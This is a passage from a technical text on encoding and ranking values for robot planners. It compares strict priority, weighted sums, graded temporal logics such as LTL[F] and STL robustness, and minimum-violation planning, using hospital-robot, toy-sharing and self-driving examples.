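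In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon also argues directly against letting small harms add up. He imagines that Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should do it however many viewers there are, because no viewer would suffer anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. The same reasoning applies to the eleven courtesies if each concerns a different visitor, because no visitor has a complaint as serious as that of the person in danger.

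The main objection to strict priority is that it allows a tiny gain on a higher level to outweigh any loss on lower levels. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one plan violates the more important specification by 3.005 and the less important one by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. Strict priority selects the first plan, which reduces violation of the more important specification by 0.001 but increases violation of the less important one by 98. This trade-off seems hard to justify for any pair of values. Measuring violations more coarsely or tolerating small losses on the higher level would avoid this result, but both depart from strict priority on the original measurements.

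Yes-or-no values avoid the decimals, but the objection still applies. If "never annoyed" ranks above "deliver on time", a robot would let a whole ward wait to spare one visitor a moment's irritation. Designers should reserve the top levels for serious matters rather than annoyance, but this requires a sharp boundary between serious and minor matters.

Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), uses a chain of cases to argue that no such boundary exists. A death seems less bad than a slightly lesser harm to a great many people, that harm seems less bad than a still milder one to many more, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step has to conclude that enough headaches are worse than a death. For the hospital robot, a similar chain could run from a horn loud enough to damage hearing down to one that is barely noticeable. A defender of strict priority has to reject some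 step, which would put two almost identical blasts on different levels, and no number of the quieter ones could then outweigh a single louder one. Scanlon's example makes a boundary somewhere plausible, but it gives a designer little help in finding it.

Threshold deontology, a middle position, treats certain prohibitions as binding even when breaking them would do somewhat more good, but not when keeping them would lead to disaster. Robert Nozick, who otherwise treats rights as strict constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), leaves open whether one may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

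A designer can write a simple version of this position as a value base with three levels. Level 1 contains "never let a hundred people die", level 2 "never kill anyone" and level 3 everything else. The robot may then kill if this is the only way to save a hundred people, but not to save ninety-nine, and courtesies never count towards the threshold. In a weighted sum, a large weight for not killing would also act as a threshold, but enough courtesies could reach it. An obvious objection to the value base is that the hundredth person makes an enormous difference while the ninety-ninth makes none. Weights avoid this jump because each person adds to the sum.

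### One order for every situation

A designer may also doubt that any single order is right everywhere. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give a self-driving car three objectives and a different order for each type of area:

| Area | First | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Busy urban streets | pedestrian safety | the others |
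| Highway | travel time | the others |
| Construction zone | avoiding uneven surfaces | pedestrian safety, then speed |

Some of these changes in priority are unnecessary. Rustagi and colleagues put travel time first on the highway because there are usually no pedestrians there. But if "endanger no pedestrian" stayed first, all routes along an empty highway would tie on it, and travel time would decide anyway. The fixed order would also be safer when somebody does walk onto the road. A yes-or-no value that is irrelevant in a situation therefore doesn't affect the ranking. Graded safety still does, because driving more slowly is nearly always a little safer, so plans seldom tie.

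If the order really does need to change, the designer can often put the change into the formulas. Suppose punctuality should outrank politeness in emergencies, and politeness should outrank punctuality at other times. The following levels achieve this with a fixed order:

1. if there is an emergency, be punctual
2. if there is an emergency, be polite
3. if there is no emergency, be polite
4. if there is no emergency, be punctual

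In an emergency, only the first two values matter because every plan satisfies the last two, while at other times only the last two matter. The robot must know at the start which case it is in, and each additional type of situation needs its own copy of the values. The robot must also be unable to affect whether the condition holds, or it could satisfy the values just by making their condition false.

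Planning is harder when the priority order changes along the route. Suppose punctuality ranks first in the corridor, and the fastest route leads through a ward where quiet ranks first. The robot enters the ward and turns back, and it repeats this forever because each choice follows the local order. Rustagi and colleagues compute a policy for each context separately, combine the policies, and check whether the goal can still be reached from every state. If it can't, they recompute the policies for the less important contexts while keeping the others fixed. Their method always finds a combined policy that avoids such dead ends if one exists. The designer still has to fix one order for every situation, but this order ranks contexts. It determines, for example, what the robot does on a road that is both urban and under construction.

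Priorities can also depend on the people involved rather than on a ranking of abstract values such as safety and comfort. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) treats every road user as having a moral claim on the car's behaviour, with some claims stronger than others. The right action then depends on who is in danger. The approach can accommodate several moral positions, so somebody still has to decide whose claims are stronger and why.

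Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose that an AI system should first work out which objectives apply in its situation and which of them it may not trade away. They focus mainly on systems such as assistants and software agents, and argue, for example, that a helpful answer doesn't justify violating somebody's privacy. They accept a single score if the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. For the hospital robot, delay and battery use probably meet these conditions, so weighting them against each other is reasonable. A patient's safety and a visitor's comfort can't legitimately be traded against each other, however well the robot can measure them.

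Context-dependent priorities make it more important for the robot to recognise its situation correctly. If it mistakes a routine delivery for an emergency, it may apply the wrong priorities, even if it follows them without error. Zhou and colleagues therefore include asking for clarification and referring a decision to a person among the actions the system can choose. A robot that doesn't know whether a delivery is urgent could ask the nurse before it sets off.

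Weights are no easier to transfer between situations. Halder and colleagues describe them as highly dependent on the scenario, easy to misinterpret and laborious to tune, partly because designers must first put quantities in different units on a common scale. A designer who moves a robot to a new hospital may have to reconsider the order of its values. With weights, the designer also has to reconsider how many minutes of delay are as bad as annoying one visitor.

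## Values that are satisfied to a degree

A designer who asks how many minutes of delay are as bad as annoying one visitor is thinking in degrees, but a yes-or-no formula does not record them. Under such a formula, further blasts of the horn make no difference once the hospital robot has annoyed somebody, and the size of the gap makes no difference once the childcare robot Rob has divided the toys unequally. The subsistence values partly compensate by counting against giving one child everything, but they do not distinguish a 3 to 2 split from a 4 to 1 split.

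Yes-or-no formulas also ignore differences between plans that satisfy them. If a safe distance is half a metre, passing a patient at 51 cm counts the same as passing at two metres. A single threshold is adequate only if differences between plans on the same side of it don't matter. The designer may want to ignore such differences, since few patients care whether a robot stays two metres away or three.

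### Kinds of degree

Degrees come in several kinds. In each row of this table, both plans violate the same yes-or-no formula.

| Kind of degree | Milder violation | Graver violation |
|---|---|---|
| How much | passes a patient at 45 cm | passes a patient at 5 cm |
| How many people | annoys one visitor | wakes a ward of twelve |
| How often | sounds the horn once | sounds the horn twenty times |
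| How long | blocks a doorway for five seconds | blocks a doorway for ten minutes |
| How late | delivers the blood a minute late | delivers the blood an hour late |

Different measures of how well a robot satisfies a value can conflict. Blocking one doorway for ten minutes causes the same total minutes of obstruction as blocking ten doorways for one minute each, but the second probably inconveniences more people, and the first inconveniences somebody more severely. A designer who wants a single number for obstruction has to decide how to weigh these measures against each other.

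Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, distinguish the quality of what happens from the quality of when it happens. Their example is a system that must eventually answer every request with either a grant or a denial. Under the yes-or-no formula, a prompt grant, a late denial and a run without any requests all count as equally good. They describe one extension of temporal logic for what happens and another for delays, though ordinary formulas can already express degrees to some extent.

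### Ladders of thresholds

A designer can replace one demanding value with a series of weaker ones, like the rungs of a ladder. For toys, a natural measure of inequality is the gap between the children's shares. The formulas that Grandi and colleagues use for counting toys are enough to express "the gap is at most $d$":

$$\text{Gap}_{\le d}=\bigwedge_{n=0}^{|T|-d-1}\Big[\big(\text{AtLeast}(\text{Adam},n{+}d{+}1)\rightarrow\text{AtLeast}(\text{Beth},n{+}1)\big)\wedge\big(\text{AtLeast}(\text{Beth},n{+}d{+}1)\rightarrow\text{AtLeast}(\text{Adam},n{+}1)\big)\Big]$$

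With $d=1$, for example, the formula requires that if Adam has at least two toys, Beth has at least one, that if he has at least three, she has at least two, and so on, and the same with the children swapped. Each rung is a value of the form $FG\,\text{Gap}_{\le d}$, so it concerns the shares at the end of the plan. The rung for $d=0$ is the original value of equality. Five toys require five rungs:

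| Rung | 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | violated | violated | violated |
| Gap at most 1 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Gap at most 2 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Gap at most 3 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Gap at most 4 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Rungs satisfied | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the ladder has a priority level to itself, counting the satisfied values, as in the method of Grandi and colleagues, ranks the splits in the right order. Ranking by inclusion gives the same result, because a plan that satisfies one rung also satisfies every weaker one, so for any two plans, one set of satisfied rungs contains the other. The designer can also put each rung on its own level. The order of these levels makes no difference if they are adjacent, but the designer can place other values between them. If "gap at most 3" is above "never annoyed"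 and "gap at most 1" is below it, Rob would annoy a visitor to avoid a 5 to 0 split, but not to turn 4 to 1 into 3 to 2.

Counting is riskier if the ladder shares a level with other values, because the number of rungs then acts as a weight. Changing the split from 4–1 to 3–2 gains two rungs, which outweigh one annoyed visitor. But if Rob hands out all five toys, the gap is always odd, so the rungs for gaps of 2 and 4 are redundant. If the designer removes them, the same change gains only one rung and the plans tie.

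A ladder for the horn needs formulas that count blasts. Let $h$ mean that the robot sounds the horn. "At least one blast" is $B_1=F\,h$, and each further count builds on the previous one:

$$B_{n+1}=F(h\wedge X\,B_n)$$

If $B_k$ means that at least $k$ blasts have occurred, then "at most $k$ blasts" is $\neg B_{k+1}$. With twenty such values, from "no blasts" to "at most nineteen", twenty blasts are worse than one, because one blast violates only the first value and twenty blasts violate them all.

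Ladders make formulas longer and can make planning slower. Counting toys by listing groups is manageable for five toys, but with twenty toys, expressing "Adam has at least ten" requires listing 184,756 groups. For the horn, planning can slow down because the planner searches a product of automata. The automaton for "at most $k$ blasts" has $k+2$ states, so the twenty automata for $k=0$ to $19$ have about $5\times10^{19}$ combinations of states. Only 21 of these can occur, one for each number of blasts from 0 to 19 and one for anything higher. The ladder therefore adds little work for a planner that uses a single counter or constructs combinations only as it reaches them.

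Choosing the thresholds is a harder problem. Toys come in whole numbers, so a ladder can have a threshold for every possible gap. Clearance is continuous, so someone has to decide where the thresholds go. If they are at 10, 20 and 30 cm, the ladder distinguishes 19 cm from 21 cm but not 21 cm from 29 cm. A finite ladder for an unbounded quantity also can't distinguish between amounts beyond its last threshold. With the twenty thresholds above, fifty blasts rank as no worse than twenty.

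A ladder can also grade the wrong quantity. Suppose Rob divides six toys among three children, and the ladder grades each split by the gap between the largest and smallest shares. Splits of 4, 1, 1 and 3, 3, 0 both have a gap of 3, so they fall on the same rung no matter how many rungs the ladder has, even though only the second leaves a child with nothing.

### Formulas with values between 0 and 1

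Instead of building a ladder by hand, a designer can use a logic in which every formula has a number as its value. Almagor and colleagues call theirs LTL[$\mathcal F$], where $\mathcal F$ is a set of functions that the designer chooses. A value of 1 means full satisfaction and 0 means none. Camacho and colleagues use the version for finite histories, which works as follows:

| Formula | Value at a given moment |
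|---|---|
| a fact | 1 if true, 0 if false |
| $\neg\varphi$ | 1 minus the value of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi\wedge\psi$ | the smaller of the two values |
| $\varphi\vee\psi$ | the larger of the two values |
| $X\varphi$ | the value of $\varphi$ at the next moment, or 0 if there is none |
| $G\varphi$ | the smallest value of $\varphi$ from this moment on |
| $F\varphi$ | the largest value of $\varphi$ from this moment on |
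| $\nabla_\lambda\varphi$ | $\lambda$ times the value of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi\oplus_\lambda\psi$ | $\lambda$ times the value of $\varphi$ plus $1-\lambda$ times the value of $\psi$ |

Without the last two rows, every value is 0 or 1, and the logic is ordinary LTLf. The degrees come from functions such as $\nabla$, which marks a formula down, and $\oplus$, which takes a weighted average. One of the formulas of Almagor and colleagues is

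$$G\big(\text{request}\rightarrow(\text{grant}\oplus_{3/4}X\,\text{grant})\big).$$

In a hospital, "request" could mean that a patient rings and "grant" that the robot is at the bedside. If the robot comes at once and stays for the next moment, the value is 1. If it comes at once but then leaves, the value is ¾, and if it arrives one moment late, ¼. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) gives the same formula with a weight of ⅔, so the lower grades become ⅔ and ⅓. Both weights rank the three cases in the same order, and the logic gives no basis for choosing between them.

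The functions can also combine different values. Camacho and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that should clean a living room and a bedroom. Their formula evaluates to 0.3 if the robot cleans only the living room, 0.7 if only the bedroom, and 1 if both. This formula is a weighted sum, but they note that the functions can also express lexicographic orders. A logic with degrees therefore does not determine whether the values are weighted or strictly ranked.

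Almagor and colleagues also show how to lower the score when a requirement is satisfied only because it never applies, as when a care robot meets the requirement to bring water to every patient who asks by staying where nobody can ask. The designer uses "and" to add the condition $\neg\nabla_{3/4}\,G\neg\text{request}$. If nobody ever makes a request, $G\neg\text{request}$ has value 1, so the condition has value ¼ and the whole formula can score no higher. Once someone makes a request, the condition has value 1 and no effect on the score. This is a rough remedy for a care robot, because the robot also scores ¼ on a night when every patient is asleep.

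A formula of LTL[$\mathcal F$] has finitely many possible values, at most $2^{n}$ if it has $n$ parts. Each fact has two values, and the temporal operators add no new ones because they only take the largest or smallest of existing values. Only the functions create new values, and they have finitely many inputs to combine. Long formulas can come close to the limit. For example, averaging $p_1$ with the average of $p_2$ and the average of $p_3$ and so on gives the facts weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so nearly every combination of true facts has its own value.

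Because there are finitely many values, a planner can try them in descending order, looking first for a plan worth 1, then for one worth the next highest value. Almagor and colleagues prove that for any formula and any set of values, there is an ordinary temporal formula that is true exactly when the first formula's value lies in that set. Their proof is for infinite runs, but finite histories require only a small change for the last moment. A ranked list of ordinary formulas can therefore reproduce everything that LTL[$\mathcal F$] expresses. LTL[$\mathcal F$] still gives the designer a more compact notation, since the ordinary formulas may be exponentially longer.

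### Discounting for delay

No finite set of grades is enough if every additional moment of delay should count. A designer can reward early arrival with a ladder of the form "within one step", "within two steps" and so on, but Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, object that this divides the future into finitely many zones, whereas the difference between near and far is gradual. They add temporal operators with a discounting function $\eta$, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each length of delay. The function must decrease with every step and approach 0. Examples are $\eta(i)=1/(i+1)$ and $\eta(i)=0.9^i$. The discounted "eventually" multiplies the value at each moment by the discount and takes the best result:

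$$[F_\eta\,\varphi]=\max_i\ \eta(i)\cdot[\varphi\text{ at moment }i]$$

With $\eta(i)=1/(i+1)$, a robot that first reaches its destination at moment 2 scores ⅓ on $F_\eta\,\text{destination}$, and one that first reaches it at moment 4 scores ⅕. Every further delay lowers the score, so arriving at moment 101 is still slightly better than arriving at moment 102.

The discount depends on the number of moments rather than elapsed time. The hospital robot's plans "ask, move" and "horn, move" both reach the destination at moment 2, so they get the same score, even though asking means waiting for the person to step aside. The original example records this wait with the fact "delayed". To reflect the wait in the discount, the designer would have to divide it into separate actions of roughly equal length, as in "ask, wait, wait, move".

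Discounting suits tasks that the robot should do soon, but it is dangerous for prohibitions, because the discounted "always", defined as $\neg F_\eta\neg\varphi$, treats later violations as less serious. If the robot endangers somebody at moment 1, its score for $G_\eta\neg\text{dangerous}$ is ½, but at moment 9 the score is 0.9. A planner could therefore improve the score by postponing the harm. Almagor and colleagues keep the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, so a designer can discount delivery times and leave the prohibition on danger undiscounted.

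The score can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't try them all, but it can test whether a score reaches a given threshold. With $\eta(i)=0.9^i$ and a threshold of ½, the robot has to arrive by moment 6, because $0.9^6\approx0.53$ and $0.9^7\approx0.48$. Later events don't affect the test. Almagor and colleagues use this idea to turn threshold questions into ordinary automata. With exponential discounting, checking whether every run of a system reaches the threshold is PSPACE-complete, as is the corresponding check for ordinary temporal logic.

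Allowing averages as well as discounts makes this checking problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves it in every case. This result applies to infinite runs. A planner with a limit on plan length has finitely many histories to score, so in principle it can always find the best one.

### Grades that need no numbers

The weights and discounts have to come from somebody. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, avoid this by deriving the grades from the formula alone. For "always $p$" they distinguish five cases, from best to worst:

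1. $p$ holds at every moment.
2. $p$ fails at only finitely many moments.
3. $p$ both holds and fails infinitely often.
4. $p$ holds at only finitely many moments.
5. $p$ never holds.

Tabuada and Neider define implication so that a small violation of an assumption excuses at most a small violation of the requirement. Suppose a robot on endless patrol must satisfy "if the corridor is always clear, the robot is always on time". In ordinary logic, a single blocked moment makes the condition false, so the robot may always be late from then on without violating the specification. Under their definition, if the corridor is blocked at only finitely many moments, the robot may be late at only finitely many moments.

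The five cases can be defined with the ordinary temporal formulas $Gp$, $FGp$, $GFp$ and $Fp$, each of which implies the next. On a finite history, $FGp$ and $GFp$ both mean that $p$ holds at the last moment, so the third case can't occur. The four remaining cases are that $p$ holds throughout, at the end but not throughout, at some point but not at the end, or never. These cases are useful for fair shares because they separate a temporary inequality from a final one. But they do not distinguish one blast of the horn from twenty, even on an infinite patrol, because both numbers are finite.

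### Distance from violation

Signal temporal logic (STL) starts from measurements instead of yes-or-no facts. Its basic statements have the form $\mu(x)\ge0$, where $\mu$ is a function of the robot's state $x$. For example, "the noise is at most 55 decibels" becomes $55-\text{noise}\ge0$. The temporal operators can have time limits. If time is in seconds, $F_{[0,10]}$ means "at some time in the next ten seconds".

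The number that STL assigns to a formula is its robustness, $\rho$. Robustness is positive if the history satisfies the formula with something to spare and negative if it violates the formula. (A robustness of exactly zero is on the boundary.) Tumova and colleagues give the standard definitions. A basic statement has robustness $\mu(x)$, "not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. For a formula $\varphi$ at time $t$, with $I$ as the time limit,

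$$\rho_{G_I\varphi}(t)=\min_{t'\in t+I}\rho_\varphi(t'),\qquad \rho_{F_I\varphi}(t)=\max_{t'\in t+I}\rho_\varphi(t').$$

The robustness of an "always" requirement therefore depends on the worst moment, and that of an "eventually" requirement depends on the best. If a robot must always stay within range of a wifi router but goes out of range for a while, the robustness of its route depends on the point furthest from the router.

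The following history shows how STL and LTL[$\mathcal F$] grade the same events. The robot makes a short noise while passing a ward. In LTL[$\mathcal F$], the designer uses two facts, "quiet" (at most 55 decibels) and "loud" (more than 70), in the formula $G(\text{quiet}\oplus_{1/2}\neg\text{loud})$. In STL, the formula is $G(55-\text{noise}\ge0)$.

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | "Always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
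| Noise in decibels | 45 | 50 | 66 | 50 | 45 | |
| $\text{quiet}\oplus_{1/2}\neg\text{loud}$ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| $55-\text{noise}$ | 10 | 5 | −11 | 5 | 10 | −11 |

At moment 2 the robot is neither quiet nor loud, so the average is ½, which becomes the value of the whole LTL[$\mathcal F$] formula. The STL robustness is −11, a violation of 11 decibels. If the peak had been 69 decibels, the LTL[$\mathcal F$] value would still be ½, but the robustness would fall to −14. Robustness also differs between plans that keep to the limit. A robot whose noise never exceeds 50 decibels has a robustness of 5, and one that stays below 45 has more than 10.

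A planner need not use this extra information. Halder and colleagues define the cost of violating a specification as $-\min(0,\rho)$, so every plan that satisfies it costs zero, and a plan that violates it costs the size of the violation. This suits noise limits, since there is little reason to make a quiet robot quieter at the expense of other values. But a designer may want to reward some extra clearance around patients in case one moves.

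### What the minimum leaves out

If the robot in the table had made 66 decibels of noise at moments 1, 2 and 3, the value would still be ½ and the robustness −11, because "always" takes the minimum and the worst moment would be no worse than before. With these formulas, both scores depend on how much noise the robot makes at its loudest, not on how long the noise lasts.

Halder and colleagues found the same problem in planning for self-driving cars. A car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle, and it can either return to the lane afterwards or not. Both manoeuvres go equally far over the line at their furthest point, so they have equal robustness for "always stay in the lane". STL also has time robustness measures, based on how long a condition continues to hold or fail, but these don't account for how far the car strays. A car that strays ten centimetres scores the same as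 one that strays two metres for equally long.

They therefore propose a measure that combines the two. At each moment of a violation, it adds the size of the violation to a weight $w$ times the fraction of the planning period for which the violation has lasted so far, and it takes the largest such sum. Suppose $w$ is 10 decibels and the planning period is the four steps in the table. The single noisy moment still scores −11. Three noisy moments in a row score −16, because the noise has lasted for two of the four steps by the end, which adds 5. The designer has to choose $w$, which determines how much extra loudness is as bad as a longer noise.

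Even this measure does not account for repetition. If the robot makes 66 decibels of noise at moments 0, 2 and 4, with silence in between, each burst has a score of −11 and so does the whole history. Three bursts therefore score the same as one, although a patient trying to sleep may find them worse than one continuous noise.

*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) gives an example in LTL[$\mathcal F$]. Two vehicles carry goods to a construction site and should avoid travelling in bad weather. The formula for each vehicle has value 0 if the vehicle violates certain basic requirements. Otherwise it has value 1 if the vehicle never travels in bad weather and ½ if it does so at least once. Although the formula has three grades, further trips in bad weather after the first do not lower its value, so it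 has the same defect as "never annoyed".

The score can likewise fail to reflect how many people are affected. If a robot should answer every patient's call promptly, the score for $G(\text{call}\rightarrow F_\eta\,\text{answer})$ depends only on the longest wait. Keeping one patient waiting for five steps while answering two others immediately scores the same as keeping all three waiting for five steps. A designer who cares most about the worst-off patient may accept this tie, but one who wants to reduce the total waiting time will not.

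### Sums, products and averages

The minimum is one way to extend "and" to degrees. Tabuada and Neider mention two other common choices, the product $a\cdot b$ and Łukasiewicz's conjunction $\max(0,a+b-1)$, and criticise earlier work for adopting the minimum without asking whether it is the best way to represent quality. Unlike the minimum, both alternatives can give a lower value when a lapse is repeated. Suppose a robot is slightly too noisy, with a value of 0.9, at each of twenty moments. The minimum is 0.9, the same as for one such moment. The product is $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$, and Łukasiewicz's conjunction gives 0.

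But the alternatives to the minimum have awkward logical properties. If "and" is computed as a product, a formula worth ½ is worth only ¼ when the designer writes it twice and joins the copies with "and". *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) compares all three choices for LTLf, in order to train neural networks with temporal rules. It finds that only the minimum preserves all the usual equivalences between temporal operators. With the other two, some operators can no longer be defined from one another and need their own definitions. A designer who replaces the minimum therefore can't rely on every familiar way of rewriting a formula.

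Averages respond to duration too, since a longer noise raises the average. Halder and colleagues accept them for simple formulas such as "always quiet", but show that they give misleading scores when a formula combines several requirements. In their example, a history violates one requirement severely, with a robustness of −100, and barely satisfies another, with 0.1. A measure called power-mean robustness scores the combination at −50, so barely satisfying one requirement halves the apparent violation of the other. If the requirements were "never dangerous" and "never annoyed", the robot would seem half as dangerous because it had barely avoided annoying people.

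Dewes and Dimitrova's overall score is also a weighted average in which the requirements of each of three vehicles have a weight of ⅙ and a shared task has a weight of ½. The system can score ⅚ even if one vehicle's own requirements score 0. This may be acceptable for a team of delivery vehicles, but a score of ⅚ doesn't show whether one requirement failed completely or all of them fell slightly short.

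Adding up violations avoids the dilution, because a satisfied requirement adds zero and so can't offset a violation. Dennis and colleagues' count of violations is a simple sum like this. But a designer who doesn't want many small violations to outweigh a large one can use separate values for the loudest noise, the total time above the limit and the number of people disturbed. The robot then has more values to rank, but a severe violation isn't hidden in a moderate total.

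### What the numbers mean

All these measures produce numbers, but how much information a number carries depends on its scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard terms in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one can say that four minutes is twice as long as two.

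Methods for comparing plans differ in how much information they require:

| Method | What the numbers must express |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | which of two plans does better on the same value |
| Judging a plan by its worst value | also whether a given breach of one value is worse than a given breach of another |
| Weighted sum | how large an improvement on one value is compared with an improvement on another |

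An example with toys shows the difference between strict priority and weights. Rob can divide five toys 3 to 2, which causes a noisy quarrel, or 4 to 1, which causes a quieter one. Quiet is worth 0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The designer is sure that 3 to 2 is fairer than 4 to 1, and that 4 to 1 is fairer than 5 to 0, but has no particular numbers in mind. Here are two ways to fill them in:

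| Fairness of 3 to 2, 4 to 1, 5 to 0 | Sum for 3 to 2 | Sum for 4 to 1 | Better by sum | Better if fairness has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |

Both sets of numbers capture everything the designer is sure of, but the weighted sum gives opposite results for them. Strict priority gives the same result for any numbers in the same order. A designer who can only put degrees in order therefore has a reason to prefer strict priority, whether or not quiet should ever be able to outweigh fairness.

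The scale also matters within a single value. Decibels are logarithmic, so ten more decibels mean ten times the sound power. Suppose one plan makes 66 decibels of noise at one moment and 50 at the next, and another makes 60 at both. The first plan has the lower average in decibels, 58 against 60, but about twice the average sound power. Its loudest moment is louder on either scale, at 66 decibels against 60. The loudest moment is when the value is least satisfied, so ranking plans by their minimum satisfaction gives the same result on both scales. The minimum ignores duration, but within one value its ranking depends only on the order of the measurements.

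That advantage disappears when "and" combines measurements in different units. Suppose a robot must stay a metre away from patients and keep its noise below 55 decibels, and it comes half a metre too close while being 3 decibels too loud. With clearance measured in metres, the robustness values are −0.5 and −3, so the noise determines the combined score, which is the minimum of the two. With clearance in centimetres, they are −50 and −3, so the clearance determines it. Rescaling both quantities to a common range avoids this, but choosing the range requires a judgement. If a value of 0 means "touches a patient" for clearance and "as loud as a vacuum cleaner" for noise, the minimum treats the two as equally bad.

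Measuring a violation precisely does not determine how bad it is. A stopwatch measures delay on a ratio scale, but a ten-minute delay is not necessarily twice as bad as a five-minute one. If a surgeon needs blood by noon, delivering it at 11:40 may be no better than delivering it at 11:50, while delivering it at 12:10 may be useless. A noon deadline then describes what matters better than a smooth discount for delay. With equality, by contrast, people may care a great deal about whether the shares are equal and less about whether the gap is three toys or four.

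Almagor and colleagues mention a method from their earlier work that gives better numbers, in which a program calculates the factors in a formula from sample histories that already have satisfaction values. A hospital could ask patients and nurses to rate a set of recorded deliveries and fit the factors to their ratings. But somebody who rates two deliveries 0.8 and 0.4 may mean only that the first was better. To use the ratings in a weighted sum, the hospital would have to ask about trade-offs directly, for example how much delay people would accept to avoid one blast of the horn.

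Strict priority works without answers to such questions, but precise measurements rarely tie, so someone still has to decide when two degrees are close enough to count as equal.

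## Combining strict priority with degrees

Precise measurements tie so rarely that strict priority leaves the lower values almost no influence. Suppose the hospital robot has to pass a ward at night, every route is between 0 and 10 decibels too loud, and the planner calculates noise to a hundredth of a decibel. If the excess noise is spread evenly over that range, two routes tie about once in a thousand comparisons. Delay, battery use and every other value ranked below noise affect the choice only in those ties, and more exact calculations would make ties even rarer.

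Because of this oversensitivity, violations of 3.005 and 100 are preferred to violations of 3.006 and 2 in the example from Halder and colleagues. The deciding digit may also be meaningless, because a planner compares predictions, which can be wrong. For the robot arm of Waldner and colleagues, the predicted position of the cube was off by about 3 cm on average, so a ranking based on millimetre differences would mostly have reflected prediction errors.

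The robustness-based cost of Halder and colleagues is zero for every plan that satisfies a value, so these plans tie and the robot chooses among them using the lower levels. When the robot has to violate a graded value, as often happens in a moral conflict, ties are unlikely and the lower levels rarely affect the choice.

### Planning for the smallest violation

Minimum-violation planning is the search for a plan that breaks its rules as little as possible. In an early version, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) gave each temporal formula a reward and looked for the plan with the highest total. Their motivating examples were a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order if a human life is in danger. The total is a weighted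 sum of yes-or-no values, so a car that leaves its lane for a second loses the same reward as one that never returns.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, replaced this with a measure of duration. They measure how badly a history violates a rule by the smallest total time they must erase from it for the rest to satisfy the rule. Multiplying that time by a weight for the rule gives the "level of unsafety". If a robot should always be quiet and is noisy for three seconds and later for another four, the erased time is seven seconds. Separate bursts add up, whereas the standard robustness of "always quiet" depends only on the loudest moment. But seven seconds at 56 decibels count the same as seven seconds at 90.

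The measure suits prohibitions better than duties. Erasing moments can't add an event that never happened, so if a robot should have recharged and didn't, its whole history has to be erased. (By convention, an empty history satisfies every rule.) The measure then equals the length of the plan, and the robot could reduce it by finishing sooner.

Reyes Castro and colleagues sort the rules into levels, add up the weighted durations of violations within each level, and compare the levels lexicographically. Among the plans that reach the goal with the least violation, they choose the fastest. To find it, they give the automaton for each rule extra transitions that let it continue after a violation but add a penalty. They then combine the automata with the car's possible movements and search the product for the route with the lowest penalty. Wongpiromsarn et al. (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous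 Systems*, state the general problem in the same way and show that it is equivalent to finding a shortest path.

Many plans tie on a coarse map with a few fixed travel times. But the planner of Reyes Castro and colleagues approaches the exact optimum as it keeps sampling new movements. With enough samples, a difference of a hundredth of a second in the wrong lane can outweigh everything on the lower priority levels.

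### Rules that nobody has ranked

In the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, designers may leave some of the graded rules unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher rule on which $x$ does better. If the rules are yes-or-no and sorted into levels, this comparison matches Grandi and colleagues' ranking by inclusion, so rulebooks extend that ranking to graded rules.

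In one example, a car comes upon an obstacle and has four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and trajectory length ranks lowest, while nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance. Trajectories b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter, but b is incomparable with c and d. If a regulator later ranks lane keeping above clearance, b becomes the best trajectory. If the regulator ranks clearance higher, c does. Neither decision reverses a comparison that the original rulebook settled. Censi and colleagues prove that settled comparisons are also preserved whenever a designer adds a priority, merges two rules of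 equal rank into one score, or adds a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else may overturn earlier results.

Leaving rules unranked does not fix oversensitivity. If nobody ranks the two specifications in the example with 3.005 and 3.006, the plans become incomparable. The robot no longer makes the questionable choice, but it also has no reason to make the sensible one.

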